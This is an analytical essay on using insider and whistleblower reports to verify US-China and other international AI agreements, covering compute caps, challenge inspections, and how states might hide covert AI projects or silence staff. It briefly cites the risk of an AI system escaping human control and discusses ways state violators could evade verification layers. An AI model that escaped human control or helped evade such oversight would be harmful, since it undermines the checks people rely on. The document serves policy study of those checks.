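# Insider reports from AI companies as a means of verifying international AI agreements

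## What insider reports would be asked to verify

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would commit states to restrict or test the AI systems that companies and government agencies on their territory build and use. Verification means checking whether each party does what it promised. Many of the proposed methods rely on equipment, such as chips that log their own activity or meters on a data center's power supply. Others rely on people, since training a large AI model takes researchers, engineers, data-center technicians and suppliers, any of whom might see a violation and tell someone outside.

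Here, an insider is anyone whose work gives them direct knowledge of an AI project, whether they work for a developer, a data center, a supplier or a government. An insider report is information about a suspected violation that an insider gives to an outside body, mainly the inspectorate, the international body that would check compliance. The inspected party is the state or company under inspection. No such inspectorate exists for AI, and no treaty between the leading AI powers gives it anything to inspect, so this section relies on proposals to describe what insiders would report on.

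### Why states would want proof

A state that limits its own AI development bears the disadvantages immediately, but the benefits depend on what its rivals do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly at the research organization RAND, that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. If a rival's poorly secured system helped terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or escaped human control, the state that held back would be harmed too. It would have weakened its own position and gained little safety.

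Evidence that a rival is complying makes a state's own restraint less risky. The prospect of detection also lowers the expected gain from cheating, because the other parties could respond before a covert project (AI development that breaks the agreement and that its sponsors hide from the inspectorate) succeeds. Reassurance may be enough if every party would prefer that all hold back rather than all race, and races only out of fear. If some party would cheat even when it knew its rival was complying, detection helps only to the extent that others act on it.

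There are already some signs of this fear. Baker and colleagues write that by 2025, technology lobbyists in the US Congress were arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead, and that the Chinese government had retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Lobbyists have their own reasons to make that argument, and it is hard to tell how much either government would regulate without this fear.

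Verification might also allow milder rules. US export controls on high-end AI chips covered more than a dozen countries when Baker and colleagues wrote, and affected harmless uses as well as military ones. A seller that could check how buyers used the chips might not need to refuse whole countries.

### The rules an agreement might contain

The simplest rule to state is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out while training a model. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each could perform per second at full speed, the share of full speed they actually reach, and the seconds they run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer that declared only half the chips would report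 about 1.6 × 10^25 and appear to comply with a cap of 2 × 10^25. Understating any of the other three quantities by half would have the same effect.

Another kind of rule would require tests before deployment. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a developer must measure how far a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce it, and show by further tests that it has done so, before releasing the model on a large scale. Verification would have to cover both the test results and whether the released model is the one that was tested.

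A limit on hardware would cap the chips a state may install or the size of the data centers it may run. A treaty that counted only the chips on a state's own soil would miss those its firms rent abroad. US export controls, a similar but unilateral measure, have had the same gap. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the advanced chips that Chinese firms can rent in data centers abroad.

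Following these rules would not guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues leave open which technical rules would achieve the policy goals behind them, and a model trained below a compute cap could still be dangerous. An engineer who fears a compliant model therefore has a safety concern, perhaps a serious one, but no violation to report to the inspectorate unless the agreement also allows reports of such concerns.

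### Declared and undeclared activity

Verification would normally start from a declaration, in which the inspected party states its chips, data centers, training runs or tests. Baker and colleagues consider large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips in use for several months, and look for methods that would work even if a state were determined to conceal a violation.

One task is to check that declarations are accurate. Inspectors would need to establish that the models and their outputs were produced in the way the party claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. A developer fails the first check if it declares a run of 10^25 operations that used three times as many, and the second if it submits false test results.

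The other task is to check that nothing is undeclared. An operator might do undeclared work in a known data center, for instance by training a model in a hall that it lists as serving ordinary cloud customers. The party might also own a data center that the inspectorate does not know about, or spread a training run over many chips in scattered places.

Undeclared sites are harder to verify because inspectors have no declaration to check. A power meter can expose a false declaration about a known building, but it cannot reveal a building that has no meter. People who work at a hidden site know that it exists and could tell someone outside it, so insider reports could add the most when inspectors do not know where to look.

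An inspected party might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could then presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

To carry out both tasks they propose six verification layers, each a set of methods that could detect violations independently of the others:

1. Security features in the AI chips would make the chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis.
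2. Network taps, which are separate devices, would intercept the data passing between chips so that analysts could look for discrepancies with the declared use.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters would give an estimate of the total computing a data center did, while secured computers checked the declared share of it, for example by re-running parts of the work.
4. Whistleblower programs would give staff a way, and a reason, to report violations.
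5. Interviews would let inspectors question personnel and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
6. National intelligence agencies would gather evidence through human sources, hacking and intercepted signals.

Satellite images and public information would supplement all six layers. Baker and colleagues write that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, but they are describing what states could eventually build, and their paper had not gone through formal peer review. They also expect the chip and device layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs do well on readiness because they are fairly simple, have precedents and need no new technology. Baker and colleagues are much more guarded about the programs' effectiveness, which depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices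 are.

The three layers that rely on people also seem less independent than a count of six layers suggests. A state that picks loyal staff and intimidates the rest weakens insider reports and interviews, and makes it harder for foreign agencies to recruit sources. A flaw in a chip's security affects none of these three layers, so combining a personnel layer with a device-based one should be more reliable than combining two personnel layers.

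Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Partly for that reason, the whistleblowing they propose is narrow in scope and non-public, unlike most of what people associate with the word.

### Reports, interviews, espionage and leaks

A technician in a country that has accepted a cap on training compute might notice that a data hall her employer declared idle has drawn full power for a month.

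An insider makes an insider report when she sends an observation to the inspectorate through a channel that the agreement created. She chooses when to report and what to report on, possibly before anyone suspects anything. Her government has agreed in advance, at least on paper, that she may do this, and the inspectorate keeps what she tells it confidential.

In an interview, inspectors come to the site, ask for the employee and choose the questions, and her employer will usually know that the conversation took place. She may never get the chance to mention the idle hall if nobody asks about it. Interviews do let inspectors compare her answers with her coworkers'. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie-detection technology might help, though they add that governments could abuse it.

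If a foreign intelligence service recruits the insider, the same observation becomes espionage. The service works for one government without the consent of hers, which will treat her as a spy. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in this method because a state may be able to use it without anyone's agreement, but they also call it more adversarial and its findings harder for third parties to verify. A service that wants to protect its source can seldom disclose all its evidence.

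An insider could also leak to a newspaper. A leak reaches everyone at once, including her employer, and journalists rather than inspectors judge whether it is true. No agreement obliges anyone to follow it up. It may also reveal secrets unrelated to the violation, which gives a government a defensible reason to punish the leaker.

These routes overlap in practice. An inspectorate might first hear of a hidden site from a newspaper or a member state's spies, and a hostile government can call any report espionage. The most reliable distinction between the routes is prior consent. A state that joined the agreement would have accepted that its own people may talk to a foreign body about its violations, a permission that whistleblower laws written for domestic authorities do not give.

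### US-China talks as of December 2026

No state has accepted anything of the kind for AI, and no binding agreement between the United States and China limits AI development. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a two-day summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement. They did agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits, and on a channel through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which nearly match, though the White House version has "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version has "AI".

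The incident channel is meant to stop an AI incident or a misunderstanding from growing into a national security crisis. Each government chooses what to send through it, so it can't be relied on for verification, which concerns information a government would rather withhold. The US broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

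Willing governments would also have little to put into it. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October opinion piece, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and neither does the White House Accord, a voluntary pact with six technology companies. In China, several agencies share oversight, and some lack the technical skill for it. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. A state cannot accurately declare what its companies do not tell it, so some early false declarations could be honest mistakes.

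The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on AI. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, there were no details of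 what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent gave the most specific result, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule would be hard to check with most of the six layers. A power meter in a data center cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike, but someone in the chain of command could report it.

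Signs for a firmer agreement are mixed at best. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His party lost both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said leaves him less room to deliver on promises to Beijing. A joint statement by Trump, Xi and Putin dealt with United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

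## The case for a formal reporting channel

Proponents of a formal channel for insider reports agree that people who work on an AI project know things about it that instruments can hardly detect. They disagree about how much a report can prove. Some argue that a reporting program could show whether a state complies even if every other verification method failed. Others treat a report as a lead that inspectors can follow, and count only what the inspectors find as evidence.

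A reporting program meant to serve as a layer of verification has to reach nearly everyone who might know of a violation, because the inspectorate will read their silence as a sign of compliance. A program meant to supply leads doesn't need that reach, because one person speaking up is enough and nobody has to draw conclusions from silence.

### Reports as a full layer

Baker and colleagues make the more ambitious case, and much of it rests on timing. Methods based on equipment take years to prepare. To estimate computing use with a small margin of error, states might have to make and install millions of devices, fitting a sensor or network tap to every AI chip in every data center. Estimates put Nvidia's shipments of its H100 chip at 1.5 to 2 million in 2024 alone. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware around the chips. By contrast, a reporting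 program needs offices, staff, legal protection and perhaps money. The September 11 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis pushed states into deep and fairly quick cooperation. If an AI disaster did the same, the parties might have to start verifying before any of the new equipment was ready.

Precedent also supports the programs, but the examples are mostly domestic. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities violations. It has legal authority over the firms it investigates, and those firms cannot jail an employee who talks. An international inspectorate would have neither advantage against a government hiding its own project. The precedents show that agencies can run such programs, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the programs would work against a state.

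A single reporting program could cover the whole verification task, since people on a project might know how much computing it used, whether the model passed the required tests and where any hidden site is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that whistleblowers and interviews could help check loosely worded safety commitments, whereas technical methods often verify only narrow claims about a model. Their report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have since proposed an international halt to progress toward superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks).

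Reports might also remain useful after changes in technology that would defeat other methods. If developers learned to train large models on thousands of scattered consumer devices, methods that monitor AI chips would miss them. Baker and colleagues expect that such a network would still need many accomplices, any of whom could report it. But they judge personnel methods unlikely to be reliable against small-scale uses of a powerful model, because such uses need few people.

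Some proposed rules would nevertheless apply to very small projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), also from MIRI, proposes prohibiting anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. A handful of people could probably hide a cluster slightly over that limit, and reports would be a weak check on them. Reports would matter more for the agreement's ban on research that advances AI toward superintelligence. An algorithm has almost no physical footprint, and the paper proposes verifying this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and similar means.

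Insider reports could also help protect the security features in a state's chips. A state that wanted to defeat them might need people to find a vulnerability, tamper with the chips by hand or slip an altered design into production. A specialist with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it has to pass approval software, several sign-offs and physical tests for anomalies. Insiders could also report a hidden data center. Satellites would miss one on the seabed, but few companies have experience of building one there, and their staff could report the job. Putting the site underground or disguising it as another kind of facility would probably cost more and involve more people than building in the open.

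### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose power meters and other devices would miss 30% of violations, and insider reports would also miss 30%. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either rate. If the two layers are independent, reports would miss 30% of the 30% that get past the devices, so 9% of violations would escape both. The two methods would together detect 91% of violations, and a third independent layer with the same miss rate would raise that to 97.3%.

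Independence here means that a violation that escapes the devices is no harder to detect through reports than any other violation. Layers that share a weakness are not independent. Suppose that in one case out of five, a state picks and watches its staff so carefully that neither reports nor interviews reveal anything, and that in the other cases each method independently misses one violation in eight. Each method then misses 30% of violations overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Together they miss about 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125), more than twice the 9% they would miss if they were fully independent, because the carefully staffed projects escape both.

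Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people an AI project needs, which would weaken every method that relies on people. Automation should do less harm to methods that rely on devices, and capable AI agents might even improve them. But a government that controls a site controls access to both its meters and its staff, so devices and reports share that weakness.

A rational violator would also cheat where detection is least likely, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues add that this approximation ignores violators who combine several small violations. Suppose devices miss 10% of violations at declared data centers and 90% at hidden ones, while reports miss 30% at both. If devices and reports miss violations independently, together they miss 3% at declared sites and 27% at hidden ones. A state that knows this will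 build a hidden site, and the inspectorate will then depend almost entirely on reports.

### How ready a program is

Scher and Thiergart rate each method's feasibility and estimate how long it would take to develop. A selection of their ratings:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI personnel | High | Under 1 year |
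| Test results that developers report themselves | High | Under 1 year |
| Secure hardware that shows the deployed model is the one tested | Medium | 1–4 years |
| AI systems that examine secret data and release only a conclusion | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Use restrictions on nearly all AI chips | Medium | 2–6 years |

A high rating does not indicate how much a method would reveal. Developers' self-reported test results get the same rating as whistleblower programs, but Scher and Thiergart warn that such results provide very little confidence on their own. They are much more positive about whistleblower programs, which they call "likely a key part" of verifying a treaty.

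Scher and colleagues' 2025 estimate of under a year seems to depend on their starting assumption that governments are strongly committed to cooperation. The program they describe would guarantee asylum to people who report violations and give them channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Governments would have to agree on who qualifies for asylum, and perhaps change their laws, before anyone could rely on the offer. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

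In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues put hardware at the center of verification. They argue that a state cannot reliably learn the details of another state's computing from outside, so methods it can use alone, such as satellites and intelligence operations, are of limited use for checking rules on computation. The inspected party has to cooperate, and chips are the easiest thing to monitor because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

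Harack and colleagues survey methods that include access to personnel and human inspectors as well as hardware, and they still conclude that verification is not yet possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses. States that accepted a less demanding agreement, or more uncertainty, might be able to start sooner. But if Harack and colleagues are right, having a reporting program ready within a year would not make a strict cap on computing verifiable by then.

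### Reports as leads

The modest version of the case avoids much of this difficulty, because a report used as a lead only has to improve on what inspectors could do without it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examine ten methods, consider none foolproof, and propose a "Swiss cheese" model in which the strengths of some methods make up for the weaknesses of others.

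A lead is especially useful when there are many places to search. Suppose a hidden data center occupies one of 2,000 industrial buildings, and the inspectorate may enter 20 a year. If it chooses at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the site within a year. Then an electrician reports that she installed an unusually large power supply in a district with 40 such buildings, and the chance rises to 50%. Her report doesn't prove that the building is used for AI, and she may not know what it is for, so inspectors would still have to go in and count the chips.

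Nuclear verification already relies on outside information. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Those agencies have satellites and spies, so this record is better evidence of how an inspectorate can use leads than of how many leads an insider channel would produce.

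An inspectorate can also act on a lead without accusing anyone. Whistleblowers may well supply inconclusive evidence, and Baker and colleagues suggest responding to it first with a request for clarification. If doubts remain, inspectors could question more staff and run more checks at the suspect site, then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case they could ask the party to switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation, and a mistaken report does more harm with each step.

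### Whether the suspected state must consent

Wasil and colleagues classify whistleblowers as "national technical means", an arms control term for methods a state can use without approval from the state it suspects, such as satellite images and customs data. If they are right, a reporting channel could work against states that never signed an agreement, or that signed one and then obstructed it.

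That seems true of only some of what a channel needs. A foreign government can set up a secure website and pay for verified information without anyone's permission. Legal support and job protection, which Wasil and colleagues also recommend, are hard to provide inside a country that opposes the channel. They concede that a determined adversary might physically or digitally block employees from contacting the inspectorate, and suggest regular in-person meetings as a possible solution. But those meetings require access to the employees, and the paper lists interviews at AI developers among the methods that need the host state's approval.

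Baker and colleagues state that a program could run without the inspected party's cooperation, but that some of the practices that make it effective, including regular contact between staff and inspectors, require it. Prior consent also separates a report from espionage, so without it an employee would have more reason to fear using the channel.

### From a report to an inspection

A state could consent in advance by signing a treaty. One draft appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Article X of the draft sets out who may report, how the parties must protect them and what the inspectorate may do with the information.

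Protection extends to anyone who, in good faith, provides credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers qualify, as do relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Violations include concealing chips, failing to declare data centers, conducting prohibited research and making false declarations. Insiders may also report other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, even if they break no rule.

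The information may go to the inspectorate or to "a Party". Read literally, this would protect an engineer in China who reported a violation to the US government, and an American who reported one to Beijing. Governments treat many such disclosures as spying, and it seems unlikely that either government would accept this wording without strong objections.

The parties would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Nondisclosure agreements could not prevent protected reports, and mistreating a person who made one would violate the treaty. The parties would also offer asylum or humanitarian protection to insiders and their families, along with travel documents and help with secure transit. Article X refers to incentives for reporting but does not specify any payment.

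Each party would run a domestic reporting channel connected to the inspectorate's own, but an insider who suspects her government would have good reason to go directly to the inspectorate. She could report anonymously or give her name. The inspectorate would have to keep her name confidential unless disclosure was strictly necessary, and having it would make it easier to ask her further questions or arrange asylum. If she stayed anonymous, nobody at the inspectorate could leak her name. Anonymity is less of a drawback when the report is only a lead, because inspectors can check the site without knowing who sent them there.

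Evidence from past cases suggests that many insiders would give their names. Beri and Baker (2026) compiled a dataset of whistleblowers and found that only 13% reported anonymously. This finding may apply less to the staff of a covert project, since people too frightened to report at all would not appear in the dataset. The whistleblowers also tended to turn to more independent, external bodies as the process went on, which supports having a channel outside the employer.

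Under Article X, a report could lead to a challenge inspection, which inspectors carry out at short notice at a suspected site:

1. The inspectorate's Information Consolidation division receives the report and analyzes it alongside information from the parties' own intelligence gathering.
2. The treaty's Executive Council considers the evidence, either because of the division's analysis or because a party has asked for an inspection. It may seek more information, take no action or propose an inspection.
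3. A majority of the council must approve the inspection.
4. The host state must open the site within 24 hours of the inspectorate's call. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
5. A team acceptable to both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection enters the site, and tells the council only what is relevant to the treaty.

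The insider has no vote in this process, and her report could easily stall in the council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council's initial members would be the United States and China. If a council of two decided by majority, both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Adding members would remove that veto but would also give other states influence over inspections in the two countries.

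The 24 hours matter more for some violations than for others. A state could hardly empty a large undeclared data center in a day while officials searched every truck that left, but it could stop a forbidden training run in a declared data center and delete the records. A report of such a run would therefore need support from logs or meters that the operator cannot alter.

Inspectors could conduct at most 20 challenge inspections a year on each party's territory, unless a majority of the council changed the limit. Insider reports would compete with government requests for those inspections, and a state with something to hide might try to use up the allowance on harmless sites.

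## The case that states can keep their insiders silent

An insider report can prompt a challenge inspection only if an insider is able and willing to send it. Some of the strongest doubts about this come from people who propose reporting programs. Baker and colleagues write that a violator could confine its project to a small group that it has vetted and monitors. They suggest ways to encourage reports, including rewards, training and asylum, but are unsure that these would overcome a determined effort to secure employees' loyalty and divide the work so that each person knows only part of it. Wasil and colleagues likewise name secrecy and keeping the organization small as the ways to evade whistleblowers.

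Scher (2026) is more optimistic in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods against covert projects, including those run by a state, like the Manhattan Project. He calls both methods well established, but his model for rewarding whistleblowers is again the domestic program of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

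Scher also considers violations by established AI companies and rogue academics. A government that wants to keep an agreement has reason to help catch these violators, and ordinary corporate whistleblowing is a reasonable guide to how well insider reporting would work against them. The doubts concern violations by the government itself.

### What a state can do that a company cannot

A state decides who learns of its covert project. It can recruit from the military and security services, investigate candidates' relatives and refuse anyone it has doubts about. Companies screen their staff too, but their employees can leave for a competitor.

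The state can also put the work where outsiders will notice little. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier than building one underwater. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, and staff can come and go without seeming out of place. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. It cites estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced AI chips have no known owner, so there may already be enough unaccounted-for hardware for hidden sites. The paper considers only technical feasibility and sets aside disputes over sovereignty, which matter a great deal for a channel between a state's employees and a foreign body.

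Companies and states also differ in how they can punish insiders. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the AI developer OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), he risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. Few employers can threaten a larger financial loss. Other AI insiders speak anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety.

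A state can imprison an insider who reports, and it can also detain her relatives or take away their jobs. It may rarely have to do this if everyone on the project knows it could. Asylum for insiders' families, as in Article X of the draft treaty, would help only those whose families can leave. A state planning a covert project could choose staff with close relatives and refuse to let those relatives travel.

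States also have more control over communications than companies do. An employee of an AI company can go home and call a regulator on her own phone, but Baker and colleagues warn that a state might block an insider's messages or even alter them. Privacy tools such as VPNs and Tor protect messages in transit, but they do not help someone who is being filmed or whose computer the state has already compromised.

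Some proposed verification measures might make reporting harder. To stop researchers from secretly doing prohibited work, Scher suggests that those at high risk could work in secured buildings without personal devices. If the host state ran the buildings, the researchers would lose one way of reaching inspectors. He also suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee interviews to guard against misconduct by the interviewers. But with an official from her own government in the room, she might be too frightened to answer legitimate questions.

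A government can also present secrecy as patriotism by telling its staff that the rival is cheating, that their project defends the country and that anyone who reports it is helping an enemy. Some of them will believe it, and the government may be right about the rival. Scher proposes that world leaders counter this by declaring publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. He cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA Director James Schlesinger ordered employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. But Schlesinger was asking them to report within their own government, and a leader running a covert project could also make the declaration Scher proposes.

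Finally, a company is subject to a government that can punish it for retaliating. The European Commission, for example, opened an online tool in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected violations of the EU's AI Act. The reports go directly to the EU AI Office and bypass national authorities, according to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a review by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. EU protection against retaliation covers them from August 2026. This shows that states can let people report directly to an international body, but EU members already share courts and legislation. The United States and China do not, and an inspectorate could not order either government to release an engineer from prison.

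### How much these powers matter

Vetting and fear can offset the risk of involving many people in a covert project. If 300 people know about the project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the state can reduce each person's chance to 0.1%, that falls to about 26%, and if it can also run the project with 30 people, to about 3%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A company can also influence its employees' chances of reporting, but it can seldom frighten its whole staff at once as a state can.

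None of this guarantees silence. A state needs people with rare skills, so it cannot always choose the most loyal. It can also misjudge people, and someone who was loyal when the project began may change her mind. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program for years, but insiders eventually exposed it.

States also differ in how far they can use these powers. An American engineer who reported a secret government project would risk prosecution, but she could turn to independent courts and a free press. A Chinese engineer would have much less protection. If a reporting channel worked better in the United States than in China, China would get more assurance than the United States, and American negotiators would have good reason to object. The difference might matter less if other verification methods, such as devices in data centers, worked equally well in both countries.

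### The espionage objection

Even a state that is complying might oppose the channel, because it would let a foreign body hold private conversations with its scientists. Its security service would worry that a rival might use those conversations to recruit spies, steal trade secrets or pressure staff.

Trade secrets are a particular problem in AI. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A researcher explaining why she thinks a declaration is false could give away a valuable training technique in a few sentences, perhaps without meaning to.

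Baker and colleagues think governments may be willing to help a formal program work, for example by letting employees talk privately with inspectors, because the program rests on consent. They also note that authorizing an international agency to spy would expose states to new intelligence risks, whereas states already live with spying by other governments. A reporting channel would not be authorized to spy, but a suspicious government may doubt that the channel's staff would keep to that limit. Scher considers whistleblower programs minimally invasive and unlikely to be misused. That seems right compared with monitoring software on every researcher's computer, but a government that fears for its secrets may not make that comparison.

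### Limits on what insiders may say

The main reply to the objection is that the parties could agree in advance on what insiders may disclose. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, an insider could describe a possible violation in general terms and give inspectors information to help them investigate. She could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code, except through technology that keeps them confidential. The parties would also agree on which questions inspectors may ask employees and what employees may tell them. If inspectors pressed an employee for trade secrets, she could tell her own side that they had broken the rules.

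Baker and colleagues also describe how an employee could check a declaration without revealing its contents:

1. The inspected party loads the relevant information, such as training code or records of how it divided its computing between projects, onto a computer that its own representative guards.
2. The inspectorate takes only a hash, a short code that a program computes from the files and that changes if anyone alters them. By comparing hashes, it can confirm that the employee is seeing the same declaration that it received.
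3. The employee reads the parts that concern her own work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see her screen or keyboard.
4. She can then tell the inspectorate whether the declaration matches what she knows.

Other proposals limit what inspectors can see or take away. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility. It lets the inspectorate's staff see training data only under supervision, with a log of their access. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, so that inspections reveal fewer unrelated secrets.

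### Whether a rival would accept the limits

There is some precedent for interviews with insiders. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. The convention also allows challenge inspections that a state may not refuse, but no state has ever requested one, so nobody knows how a government with something to hide would respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps states' nuclear declarations confidential. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that AI developers might be more willing to take part in a scheme that kept their declarations confidential too.

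But the proposed limits have a serious weakness. To find out whether inspectors asked improper questions, a government has to ask its employees about their meetings. It can then also ask what they said, and an employee who reported a violation would have to lie to her own security service. Inspectors could ask everyone the same questions and keep every meeting to the same length, so that these didn't reveal who had reported a violation. This would protect good liars more than other employees.

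The limits also do little to protect secret locations. A report that a warehouse contains thousands of AI chips reveals no code, but it may reveal what the government most wants to hide. Scher and colleagues favor gathering chips in known facilities partly because the chips would be easier to disable if a state tried to break the agreement. A defense ministry could therefore regard a report of a hidden site as targeting information. Forbidding insiders to disclose locations would remove this fear but make most reports of hidden sites useless.

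A rival state might well accept a narrow version of the channel, in which inspectors ask named employees at declared sites a fixed list of questions. It would be much less likely to let any employee, soldier or official contact the inspectorate at any time about any place. But the named employees would not include the staff of hidden sites, so the version a rival would accept most readily would do least to find covert projects. Supporters could reply that even a narrow channel would catch false declarations, and that governments frightened enough to limit AI development might accept a broader one. Wasil and colleagues also expect a state's willingness to accept intrusive checks to depend on how much it fears AI and distrusts its rivals.

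### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement between supporters and doubters comes down to the following questions:

1. **What can each employee see?** Supporters expect technicians, suppliers and researchers to notice things that contradict a declaration. Doubters expect compartmentalization to leave most of them with nothing they would recognize as a violation.
2. **How many people have to know?** Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, but automation could greatly reduce that number.
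3. **Have insiders exposed secret state programs in the past?** It also matters how long this took, since a report that comes after a covert project has succeeded is of little use.
4. **What makes AI employees speak, and what stops them?** Those who have already spoken out mostly faced companies rather than security services.
5. **Can a report get out safely?** The inspected state may try to block every route that supporters propose.
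6. **Can inspectors recognize a true report?** Some reports will be honest mistakes, and a rival may plant others.
7. **Would payments, leniency or signed attestations change people's decisions?** They would have to work on people whom a state had chosen for their loyalty.
8. **Would the threat of a report deter a state?** A state that trusts its staff may cheat anyway, even if the same threat would stop a company.

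## Which violations different employees could see

Employees can report only what their jobs let them notice. Baker and colleagues sort violations into three types and name the employees who would probably have information about each. The table uses their list of jobs and adds invented examples of what those employees might observe. A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together.

| Violation | Who would have information | What they might observe |
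|---|---|---|
| False declaration about a declared run | Researchers and engineers on the run; staff who help deceive the inspectors; officials and managers who plan or order the violation | The real training data, code or test results differ from the declared ones |
| Undeclared use of a known cluster | The same groups, plus staff who manage the cluster | Chips that the developer listed as idle are running a job |
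| Undeclared cluster | Researchers, deceivers and officials as above, plus construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; people who design and install the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff | Thousands of AI chips arrive at a building that the owner calls a warehouse |

Violations that take up more physical space have more witnesses, but most of the extra witnesses know little about AI. An electrician at a hidden site may never learn what the chips are for, while the few researchers who know a test result is false understand what that means.

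### False declarations about declared work

When a developer has declared a training run, the inspectorate knows that the run exists and where it took place, so the people who built the data center or supplied its power have nothing to add. But the researchers and engineers who worked on the run could notice that the developer has misstated where a model came from or what it can do.

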